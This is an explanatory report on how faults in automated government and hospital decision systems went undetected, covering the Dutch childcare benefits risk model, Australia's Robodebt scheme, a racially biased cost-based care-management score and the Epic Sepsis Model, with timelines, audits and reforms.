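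The parents' debts created a second feedback loop. Benefit debts were one of the model's indicators, so if the office wrongly demanded money from a parent who could not pay, its mistake could raise that parent's score the next time. The inquiry found that officials checked the same people repeatedly, but it did not measure how often debts were the reason.

### Warnings from 2009 to 2021

| Date | Warning or event | Response |
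|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Benefits staff sense that decisions are wrong but may not depart from their instructions | Stricter enforcement from 2010 |
| 2013 | The deputy ombudsman questions the nationality indicator | The office explains the indicator and keeps it |
| 2016 | Deloitte, the consultancy that helped build the model, warns that the office does not retrain it regularly | The model stays in use |
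| March 2017 | Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits office, writes that it has wronged parents in a fraud case and should compensate them | Managers do not follow the advice |
| April and July 2017 | The data protection authority receives tips about the use of nationality | The tax administration denies selecting parents by nationality |
| August 2017 | The national ombudsman calls the treatment of 232 families disproportionately harsh | The families wait more than two years for compensation |
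| From 2018 | The newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws report on the scandal | Members of parliament press for documents |
| October 2019 | The Council of State abandons the all-or-nothing reading | Officials can reduce a benefit in proportion to the error |
| July 2020 | The data protection authority publishes its findings | The office formally ends the model |
| December 2020 | A first parliamentary inquiry reports "unprecedented injustice" | The government resigns on 15 January 2021 |

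The office had stopped using the model in November 2019 because the staff who would have checked its selections had to handle a growing number of objections and complaints from parents instead.

The detection lag differs between the two main harms. According to the tax administration, the harm from the nationality indicator began in April 2013. The data protection authority could document it only from March 2016 because no records of earlier training survived. If the government's July 2020 response to the authority's report counts as recognising the discrimination, the lag from April 2013 was seven years and three months.

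The response lag is negative because the office removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018, 21 months before the report. It did so because the indicator no longer helped to predict errors. It kept the indicator in the rent model until at least April 2019 because it still had a little predictive value there. The office might therefore have continued discriminating in the childcare model if the indicator had still helped to predict errors.

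The harsh recoveries lasted longer. After the documents of 2009, almost eight years passed before Palmen, an adviser inside the office, described the harm in a memo, and more than eleven before the government fully accepted it. On the day it resigned, the government called the affair a "black page" in its history, according to its later reply to the Tweede Kamer. The most effective measure against the recoveries was a court ruling in October 2019, two years and seven months after Palmen's memo.

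The data protection authority published its report 39 months after the first tip. The false denial of July 2017 probably accounts for some of that time, since the authority depended on the benefits office for answers and the office's director did not correct the denial until April 2019.

### Why the warnings failed

The 2024 inquiry concluded that government, parliament and the courts had been "blind" to people and the law. Its criticism of parliament carries extra weight because the committee's members were themselves members of parliament. Parliament had approved badly designed laws and demanded tougher action on fraud, and journalists had encouraged it. Administrative judges knew of desperate cases but still tended to side with the authorities. When parents lost their appeals, it appeared from the records that the office had treated them correctly.

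Officials had also stopped distinguishing between fraud and mistakes. This probably made complaints easier to dismiss, because officials who believe someone is a fraudster expect that person to protest.

Financial pressure made things worse. The tax administration had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs, so a wrongful demand for repayment could count as a success. The model's evaluations had a similar fault. According to the letter to the Tweede Kamer, the office regularly reviewed the model's technical performance, the handling of cases and the yield, but paid too little attention to the model's purpose and overall results. The office did not properly examine who was receiving the highest scores until late 2019, when it did so for an outside advisory committee. It already had the necessary data, and comparing incomes and nationalities required only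 a small table.

Nobody had made such a comparison at the start, partly because the model was rushed into use in 2013. On 21 April a television programme exposed the Bulgarian fraud. Four days later, senior officials decided to speed up work on the model, and staff developed, tested and launched it over the long weekend of the king's inauguration, from 27 to 30 April. The office did not assess the model's effects on privacy, and neither did Deloitte, which assumed that this was the office's job.

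The official accounts disagree about whether staff tested the indicators. According to the letter, staff checked them against past cases in 2013 and used only those with predictive value. The inquiry found that staff had done no statistical testing beforehand. Staff had only a single weekend, which left little time for anything beyond training the model. Both accounts may be partly right, since training shows which indicators match past decisions, but not whether those decisions were right.

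In 2016, Deloitte warned that staff did not understand the risk scores, even as other teams were using them more. The warning comes from an internal presentation that a former Deloitte manager gave to the inquiry, so it may be biased in the company's favour. In written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the inquiry explained that it had not studied whether officials used nationality with intent to discriminate.

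### Compensation, still unfinished in 2026

Parents whom the government recognises as victims receive at least €30,000 and can claim more if their losses were greater. Officials had completed nearly all the individual assessments by mid-2026, according to the government progress report *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (1848.nl, 2026). Claims for further damages are taking longer. The government wants every eligible parent to have an offer by the end of 2027, but the foundation that handles many of these claims completes about 300 a month and needs to complete at least 675, according to *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (Hart van Nederland, 2026).

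Sandra Palmen, who wrote the 2017 legal advice, is the minister who has to speed up the work. In October 2026 the government sent parliament a bill that sets clearer steps and deadlines for parents and the municipalities that support them (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

The compensation scheme has repeated the original failure to act on internal warnings. NRC found that officials had warned for years that the ministry was recognising too many people as victims, and that senior civil servants and politicians ignored them. This delayed help for the real victims. The ministry will not ask people who were wrongly recognised to return the money.

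The number of people owed money may also grow. In a judgment published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. Three members of parliament, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, put questions to the government about the judgment on 3 December (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

### The algorithm register and later Dutch cases

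Unlike the previous one, the benefits office's next selection tool looks for specific oddities, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession, rather than learning from past cases. Its designers refused to reuse the old examples of correct and incorrect applications. The official knows why the tool selected an application and tells the applicant. In September 2021 the office decided to try the tool on 500 applications for rent benefit.

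Amnesty International had asked for a public register of the algorithms that Dutch authorities use, and the government opened one in December 2022. An entry typically describes what a system is for, what data it uses and how people supervise it. Registration was voluntary at first, so an agency could use an algorithm without listing it. In January 2023 the data protection authority began coordinating oversight of algorithms across Dutch regulators.

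A case at DUO, the agency that pays student grants, soon tested these reforms. Since 2012 DUO had used a risk profile to decide which students to check for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The profile used type of education, age and distance from the parents' home, but not nationality. In June 2023 journalists reported that the students accused of fraud were overwhelmingly from migrant families. Later research confirmed that DUO had checked students with a non-European background more often. DUO had kept using the profile for 29 months after the government resigned over the childcare scandal.

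After the story came out, the authorities acted much faster than in the childcare case. DUO stopped using the profile that summer, the education minister apologised in March 2024, and the government set aside €61 million that November to repay students. But it was again outsiders who found the harm. A register entry could have listed the profile's three inputs, none of which was origin, without showing which students DUO was actually checking.

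Amsterdam did better with Smart Check, a model that looked for errors in welfare applications. The city tested an early version for bias, found that it wrongly flagged migrants too often, and adjusted it. In a live pilot in 2023, the adjusted model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women too often instead. Because the city had compared the model's mistakes across groups from the start, it abandoned the model after the pilot, before using it on all applicants.

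## Australia's automated welfare debts

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated system, which became known as Robodebt, to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare benefits. The system compared two sets of records and applied fixed rules to the differences. It did not use machine learning and was much simpler than the Dutch risk model, but it repeated one error on a huge scale while evidence of that error accumulated in the government's own files.

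The Department of Human Services ran Robodebt through Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy. Much of the evidence about what the two departments knew comes from a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview chapter of its findings.

### How income averaging created debts

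Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what they earn in each fortnight, so someone who earns well for half the year can still receive payments in the other half. But the tax office's records showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole financial year. Robodebt divided that total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had declared.

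Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. She truthfully declares no income for those 13 fortnights. If her employer's record covers the whole financial year, the calculation is:

A$26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = A$1,000 a fortnight

She now appears to have left A$1,000 of income unreported in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits. If her benefit was A$500 a fortnight and an income of A$1,000 would have reduced it to zero, the system calculates a debt of A$6,500 (13 × A$500), although she owes nothing. The department could add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to A$7,150.

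Averaging is reliable only for people who earned the same amount every fortnight of the period. Few people who need benefits for part of a year have such steady earnings, so the method worked worst for many of the people it was used to check.

### Removing the human checks

Human Services had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but only to choose files for review. Each year, officers examined the 20,000 or so files most likely to involve an overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required employers to provide details. They used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement.

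Robodebt was the main part of a budget package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. To achieve this, Human Services planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years and wanted most of them to run online without an officer. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week. Its officers had previously reviewed about that many files in a year.

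The letters told people to go online and explain the difference between the two records. If they did not reply, or could not provide acceptable evidence, the system averaged their income and the department demanded the money. Recipients had to disprove debts going back up to five years, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Schneider points out in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the department had the legal power to obtain those documents itself.

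Staff had left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. Many former recipients had moved house and never saw a letter, and some first heard of their debt from a debt collector. Replying could also leave people worse off, as some correctly confirmed the annual figure without any warning that the system would then average it.

Human Services could have predicted from its 2015 pilots that most people were likely to end up with an averaged debt, because only about 40% of people in the pilots made contact. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had an averaged debt, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

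### Appeals as an unread signal

People could challenge a debt at the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. In 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate because the department had used averaging, according to Justice Emilios Kyrou's speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Federal Court of Australia). Members accepted averaging in about 114 others, so the tribunal rejected it in roughly four out of five of these cases. The Royal Commission found that members had not considered the relevant law when they decided in the department's favour, The Canberra Times reported.

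Tribunal members held that an average could not, by itself, prove what somebody had earned in a particular fortnight. This applied to every debt the department had calculated this way, so even a single ruling should have led it to check the whole scheme. The tribunal's reasoning mattered more than the success rate on appeal, since a high rate can be misleading when people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

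Terry Carney, a law professor who had served on the tribunal and its predecessors for almost 40 years, ruled in March 2017 that averaging was unlawful. He did so four more times that year. His rulings affected only the individual cases.

The tribunal held first-tier hearings in private and did not publish the decisions, so people who received debt letters could not learn that others had beaten the same kind of claim. Second-tier decisions were usually public, but a case reached that tier only if one side appealed, and the department never appealed against these rulings. Carney argues in a University of Sydney article (2023) that the government deliberately "gamed" the tribunal by not appealing against any of 220 adverse rulings, because publicity would have put the scheme at risk. The Royal Commission found that the lack of appeals did shield the government from bad publicity, but this doesn't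 prove the motive.

Neither department had a system for reviewing the rulings together, according to the Law Society Journal. When Human Services lost a case, it followed the tribunal's order for that person, gathered other evidence and went on averaging everybody else's income. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, and said that staff could not read all of the roughly 13,000 rulings a year (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)). Her point about reading every ruling is fair, but keeping a running count of overturned decisions, which a later section covers, would have taken much less work.

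Some of the staff responsible missed the pattern, while others noticed it and did not act. The inquiry's exhibits include an internal email whose subject line announces a third successful appeal against the online system and adds "now there's a fourth!" (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Table of AAT1 Decisions relating to the Robodebt Scheme* (2023)).

The number of appeals did not reflect the size of the problem. The tribunal made fewer than 600 decisions about averaging, but several hundred thousand people had averaged debts. To appeal, people had to work out what had gone wrong from notices that did not explain the calculation, and many were ill, poor or frightened.

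The rulings had some effect only after Carney left the tribunal. His term ended in September 2017 and the government did not renew it. The Royal Commission did not find enough evidence to infer that the government was trying to prevent scrutiny. Carney could now criticise the scheme publicly, and pointed out in AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018) that the department had never appealed against its many defeats. In mid-2018 another tribunal member relied on one of his articles in finding averaging unlawful. Human Services referred that decision to Social Services, which asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. The firm's draft advice of August 2018 concluded that averaging was not permissible. Social Services never had the draft finalised, and averaging continued for another 15 months.

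### The other warnings

The warnings had begun before the first debt letter.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law | Social Services raises its concerns with Human Services in early 2015 |
| February 2015 | A Human Services briefing tells ministers that the law would need to change | In March the proposal for cabinet omits averaging and says that no new law is needed |
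| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press reports wrong debts and a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Services writes to the minister about averaging | Ministers defend the scheme. Human Services pauses the online system for improvements, then resumes |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz's draft advice | None |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advise that averaging cannot prove the debt in a court case | Human Services reduces that person's debt to zero and asks for more advice |
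| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, agrees that averaging alone is not enough | The government settles the next court case and stops raising debts this way |

Frontline compliance officers also saw the system fail and struggled with it, as recipients did. The online part worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary workers to deal with inquiries. The Royal Commission later recommended that managers review and respond to feedback from frontline staff, which suggests they had not been doing so.

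The best chance to stop the scheme early was probably an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies. The investigation began in January 2017, and the Ombudsman asked whether the scheme was legal. Social Services supplied new advice that supported averaging as a last resort, but not the contrary advice from 2014. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 advice but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns.

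In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised technical faults but found that the system calculated accurate debts "based on the available information". That qualification hid the main problem, which was that correct arithmetic could still produce a false debt. The debt in the example above is false because the available information does not include what the woman earned in each fortnight. The Ombudsman had doubts about the scheme's legal basis but left them out of the report. Ministers and officials then cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful, so the weak investigation protected Robodebt more than no investigation would have.

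Two people who challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019 finally forced the government to stop raising debts based on income averaging alone. In the first case, *Masterton*, Human Services avoided a ruling on averaging by recalculating the debt as zero. The second, *Amato*, ended in a settlement and a court declaration that averaged income could not establish that a debt existed. The government announced the change on 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement became final.

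The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme dates the first pilot to April 2015, four years and seven months earlier. The length of the detection lag depends on whose knowledge is counted. The Royal Commission thought the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by the beginning of 2017. Measured to that point, the detection lag was about 21 months, and the response lag was about 34. But Human Services had put the legal problem in writing before the pilot began, so better monitoring alone would probably not have stopped the scheme.

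### Who was responsible

The Royal Commission found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also criticised the oversight bodies, including the Ombudsman and the tribunal, for failing to hinder the scheme. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, including Scott Morrison, who had approved further work on the proposal as social services minister in 2015 and later became prime minister.

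In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials preparing the cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It judged all six on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than a criminal court uses. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, partly because a court could not use key admissions they made during the investigation.

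### The debts, the deaths and the compensation

In 2020 the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off a further A$1.751 billion in debts that it had based wholly or partly on averaging. It had demanded this money without adequate proof. Some recipients had been overpaid, but the department had not established by how much, so the totals may include money that people did owe.

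The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Schneider. The timing alone does not show that the notices caused the deaths, and suicide usually has more than one cause. The financial harm is easier to attribute to Robodebt. The inquiry also found that the scheme had traumatised people who might have owed nothing.

Victims began a class action on the day the government abandoned averaging, and the government settled it in November 2020, on the day set for trial. About A$112 million went to victims in 2022, mostly in small payments for lost interest. Their lawyers appealed against this settlement in September 2024, and the following year the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.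 (Services Australia is the successor to Human Services.)

About 125,000 registered claimants will share the money, an average of A$3,800 each. Those who chose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, but payments based on individual assessments will not begin until mid-2028, more than eight years after averaging ended. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, above the A$1.7 billion the budget package was supposed to save.

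### Slow reform of automated decisions

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body with the power to audit them. Agencies would have to explain in plain language how their systems work and let independent experts examine the rules. This might have exposed Robodebt quickly, because a welfare lawyer who saw the averaging rule could have recognised that it conflicted with the law. The commission also wanted senior officials to be told about important tribunal rulings, and the tribunal's replacement to publish them.

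In November 2023 the Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. A public consultation on the framework for automated decision-making closed in January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026, *AI Consumer safety priorities* (Rowland, Wells and colleagues) still listed the framework as something to develop.

Some smaller changes have come sooner. Drafting guidance from March 2026 states that a system needs express legal authority to make administrative decisions under legislation (Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026)). But the guidance is for officials preparing new laws, and Robodebt went ahead because officials told cabinet it did not need a new law.

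Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in September 2026 that would require human oversight of high-risk automated decisions and a fast right of review. She cites an algorithm that, by her account, determined older people's care funding for most of a year with no human able to override it. The government changed this only after complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate (Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026)). Her bill is unlikely to pass without the government's support.

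The government began suspending some of the most severe automated penalties for job seekers more than two years ago because of faulty software and failures to apply the law correctly. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examined whether agencies had lawfully used automation to cancel people's payments. In October 2026 the employment department confirmed that the suspended penalties would resume the following week (Brookes 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*). The department says it is changing the software and improving staff training, but welfare advocates say the government has not shown how it has fixed the unlawful decisions.

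## Two hospital risk scores found faulty by outside researchers

Many hospitals in the United States use software that gives each patient a risk score to help staff decide who needs attention first. Outside researchers found serious faults in two of these scores after years of use. One, which health systems used to choose patients for extra care, gave Black patients the same scores as healthier white patients. The other was supposed to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but missed two-thirds of the cases when researchers tested it. People in the Dutch and Australian cases could at least see that something had gone wrong because they received letters demanding money, whereas a patient whose score was too low received no letter and had nothing to appeal.

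### A score that predicted cost instead of need

Health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra appointments with their doctors. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to pick the patients likely to benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. The study did not name it, as Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* noted. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro. Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, sold it, and health systems used it for 100 million people, according to KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019).

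The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, treatments and costs, to predict the cost of their care the next year. Race was not an input. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the programme. Doctors considered whether to enrol their other patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

The score used cost as a proxy for need. Obermeyer (2024) explained to a US Senate committee, in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that health datasets contain costs but have no variable for future health needs. The proxy looked sensible because sick people generally cost more than healthy ones.

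But Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty keeps some patients from using their insurance, because they can't take time off work, find child care or get to a clinic. They also suggest that some Black patients trust doctors less, or that doctors treat them worse. In one trial, Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor.

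The kinds of care Black patients received fit these explanations. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if they often got care late. The software correctly predicted their lower total costs and therefore ranked them as less in need. Cost was the wrong thing to predict, even though the cost data were accurate. The Dutch risk model's data, by contrast, may have been distorted because they came partly from officials' choices about whom to check.

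### The audit, step by step

The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and used records from 2013 to 2015. Their main sample was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. The audit went as follows:

1. They matched each patient's score with the medical records for the year that the score was meant to predict.
2. They compared the number of active chronic conditions in Black and white patients with similar scores. At the 97th percentile, where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and white patients 3.8.
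3. They repeated the comparison with blood pressure readings and laboratory results, which show how severe an illness is. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.
4. They compared the two groups' costs in the same way and found almost no difference.
5. They simulated how the selection would change if patients at the cut-off were equally sick regardless of race.
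6. They trained new models to predict other things, including health, and looked at whom those models would select.

A hospital that had its own patients' scores and records could have done the first four steps with little more than a spreadsheet, though the last step takes more skill. None of the steps requires access to the software's internals, because the audit only compares the model's predictions with what happened.

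In the simulation, the researchers compared white patients just above the 97th percentile with Black patients just below it, and swapped them when the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cutoff were equally sick, which raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% shows how large the gap was, but a better model would probably not reach it. The simulation used conditions recorded in the year being predicted, which no model could have known in advance. It also moved only Black patients up, although some very sick white patients were presumably below the line too. The researchers' own model for predicting chronic conditions gives a more realistic figure of 26.7% for Black patients' share of the top 3%, compared with 14.1% for a model trained on the same data to predict costs.

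### Why a check on cost would have passed

Whether the score looked fair depended on which outcome someone compared it with.

| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the predicted year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the predicted year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

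Anyone who checked only how well the software predicted cost would have concluded that it was accurate for both groups. The industry did judge these products by cost, and the Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten of the most widely used, including this one, by how well they predicted it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity test would also have cleared the model, because cost is a reliable and well-measured quantity. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, which cites this case, includes the question the industry had failed to ask, whether the predicted outcome is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs.

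Predicting health instead of cost would have made the score somewhat less accurate at identifying high-cost patients. The 3% of patients ranked highest by the researchers' cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the 3% ranked highest by their health model. But the health model's top 3% had 14.8% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 10.5% for the cost model's. The health model therefore seems better suited to a programme meant to help people manage chronic illness.

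Doctors had the final say for many patients but corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if enrolment had depended only on the score. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. A doctor looking at one patient's score could not see that white patients with the same score tended to be healthier.

### The developer's response

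After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested keeping the model's inputs and training process but changing what it predicted, from cost alone to an index that combined health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers hoped to include such improvements in a later version of the product.

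UnitedHealth was more defensive in public, saying the study had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to the Star Tribune. It added that the product identified gaps in care, which health systems and doctors could address. The statement about cost was true, but health systems were using the score to find people who needed help. Obermeyer told the senators that many developers of cost predictors still claimed their products predicted health risks or needs.

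On 25 October 2019, the day the study appeared in print, New York State's health and financial regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, calling on the company to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it.

The earliest scores in the study date from 2013, and the developer had confirmed the bias by October 2019, so the detection lag was probably at least five years. Researchers had already known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients with the same needs, which was a warning sign. There is no clear date for effective action, because Obermeyer said in February 2024 that many of the biased algorithms were still in use.

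The study shows which patients the score passed over, but not what happened to them. Care management programmes are widely considered effective, so some of these patients probably became sicker than they would have with the extra help.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a model to predict sepsis from patient records. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient from 0 to 100, updates the score every 15 minutes, and alerts staff when it passes a threshold. An early warning could save lives, since according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), mortality is 4% higher for each hour of delay in treatment.

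Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on the records of 27,697 University of Michigan patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays over ten months in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

The study measured the model's discrimination, or how well it distinguished patients who developed sepsis from those who did not, using the usual measure, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. The Epic model's AUC was 0.63, which the researchers called "substantially worse" than the performance Epic had reported.

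The model's sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis whom it flags, was 33%, according to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions. The model raised alerts on 18% of all patients, and only 12% of those had sepsis. In 1,000 hospital stays, about 70 would involve sepsis. The model would flag roughly 180 stays, including about 23 of the sepsis cases, and miss the other 47.

Doctors and nurses look for sepsis themselves, so they may catch a case that the model misses. These figures therefore show that the model was a poor warning system, but not how many patients came to harm because of it. False alarms also take up staff time and may lead staff to ignore later alerts.

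### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic and the researchers disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. According to the NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung research institute, the Michigan team used diagnostic criteria from Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whereas Epic's definition relied on sepsis-related treatment and care. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but considered a definition based on billing codes alone imprecise and of little clinical use.

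A warning is useful only if it comes before the staff have noticed the problem. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so when a doctor ordered them for a suspected infection, the score could rise and trigger an alert about something the doctor already knew. An evaluation of the model that dates sepsis from its treatment or from a billing code may count such an alert as a success.

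Results at other hospitals varied widely. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), outside tests of the first version gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, who tested it in two county emergency departments, were among those who found that it performed poorly (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024).

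### Tests of the second version

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. It also uses a clinical definition of sepsis, based on failing organs around the time of a suspected infection. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases there.

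| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged visits with sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a reliable early score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

This time the independent results broadly agreed with Epic's. The old version, running silently in the background, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one did better at every site. The new version did nearly as well, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only alerts that came before a doctor had ordered antibiotics or tests for infection, so its accuracy did not depend only on what doctors already suspected.

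The thresholds in the table are a good reason for each hospital to run its own test. At Michigan, the model needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, so it would have caught fewer at Emory's threshold of 37.

False alarms were still common because few visits involved sepsis. At MetroHealth, the rate was about 18 in every 1,000 visits analyzed. At the threshold in the table, the model would flag about 11 of these 18, along with roughly 40 visits without sepsis.

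The burden of alerts looks heavier when each score is evaluated separately. In a test of whole visits, any high score before sepsis begins can count as a correct prediction, even one several days earlier. When Wong and colleagues counted only sepsis that began within 12 hours of a score, staff would have had to check or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each real case. The researchers suggest silencing repeat alerts for a few hours, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

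The table's last column covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available. The study left these patients out because Epic had advised against using scores from that period, so the AUCs exclude some of the patients who became ill fastest. The study also did not measure whether the new version saves lives. The new version's alerts may have influenced which patients doctors tested and treated for sepsis, which could make the model look more accurate than it is.

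In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of the model. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. A hospital can test the model itself and switch it off without waiting for Epic to recognise a fault, but it has to know that there is a reason to test it.

### Why the faults stayed hidden

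Hospitals already had the evidence in both cases, because they stored the risk scores and recorded which patients had diabetes or developed sepsis. But nobody had a clear duty to compare the scores with those records.

The developers owned the models and the hospitals used them, so each could expect the other to do the checking. Omar writes in *Unabashed Bias* that the bias in the cost score was hard to identify because the algorithm was a "black box". The developer stressed the algorithm's accuracy at predicting cost and called on its customers to make sure that underserved patients received effective care. The secrecy made the bias hard to explain but did not prevent anyone from detecting it, since an audit needs only the scores and the outcomes.

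In *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, Obermeyer (2025) told a House of Representatives committee that vendors of electronic records commonly restrict access to data such as heart traces and medical images, or charge fees for connecting to them. He co-founded a company that supplies health data and evaluates medical AI, so he has an interest in wider access. The audit of the cost score did not need such data.

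Each hospital also saw only its own patients. A small health system with 2,000 scored patients would have 60 in the top 3%, perhaps ten of them Black. A difference of one chronic condition between groups that small could easily be due to chance. The developer had data on millions of patients and could have measured the gap precisely, but did so only after the researchers had shown it what to look for. A hospital where the sepsis model reached an AUC of 0.83 had little reason to suspect it was failing elsewhere.

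Staff were also more likely to notice false alarms than missed cases. A nurse who answers ten false alarms in a shift knows that the model is unreliable. But when the model misses a case, staff have no alert to complain about, and they diagnose the patient in the usual way, perhaps later than they should have.

### Local checks and adverse event reports

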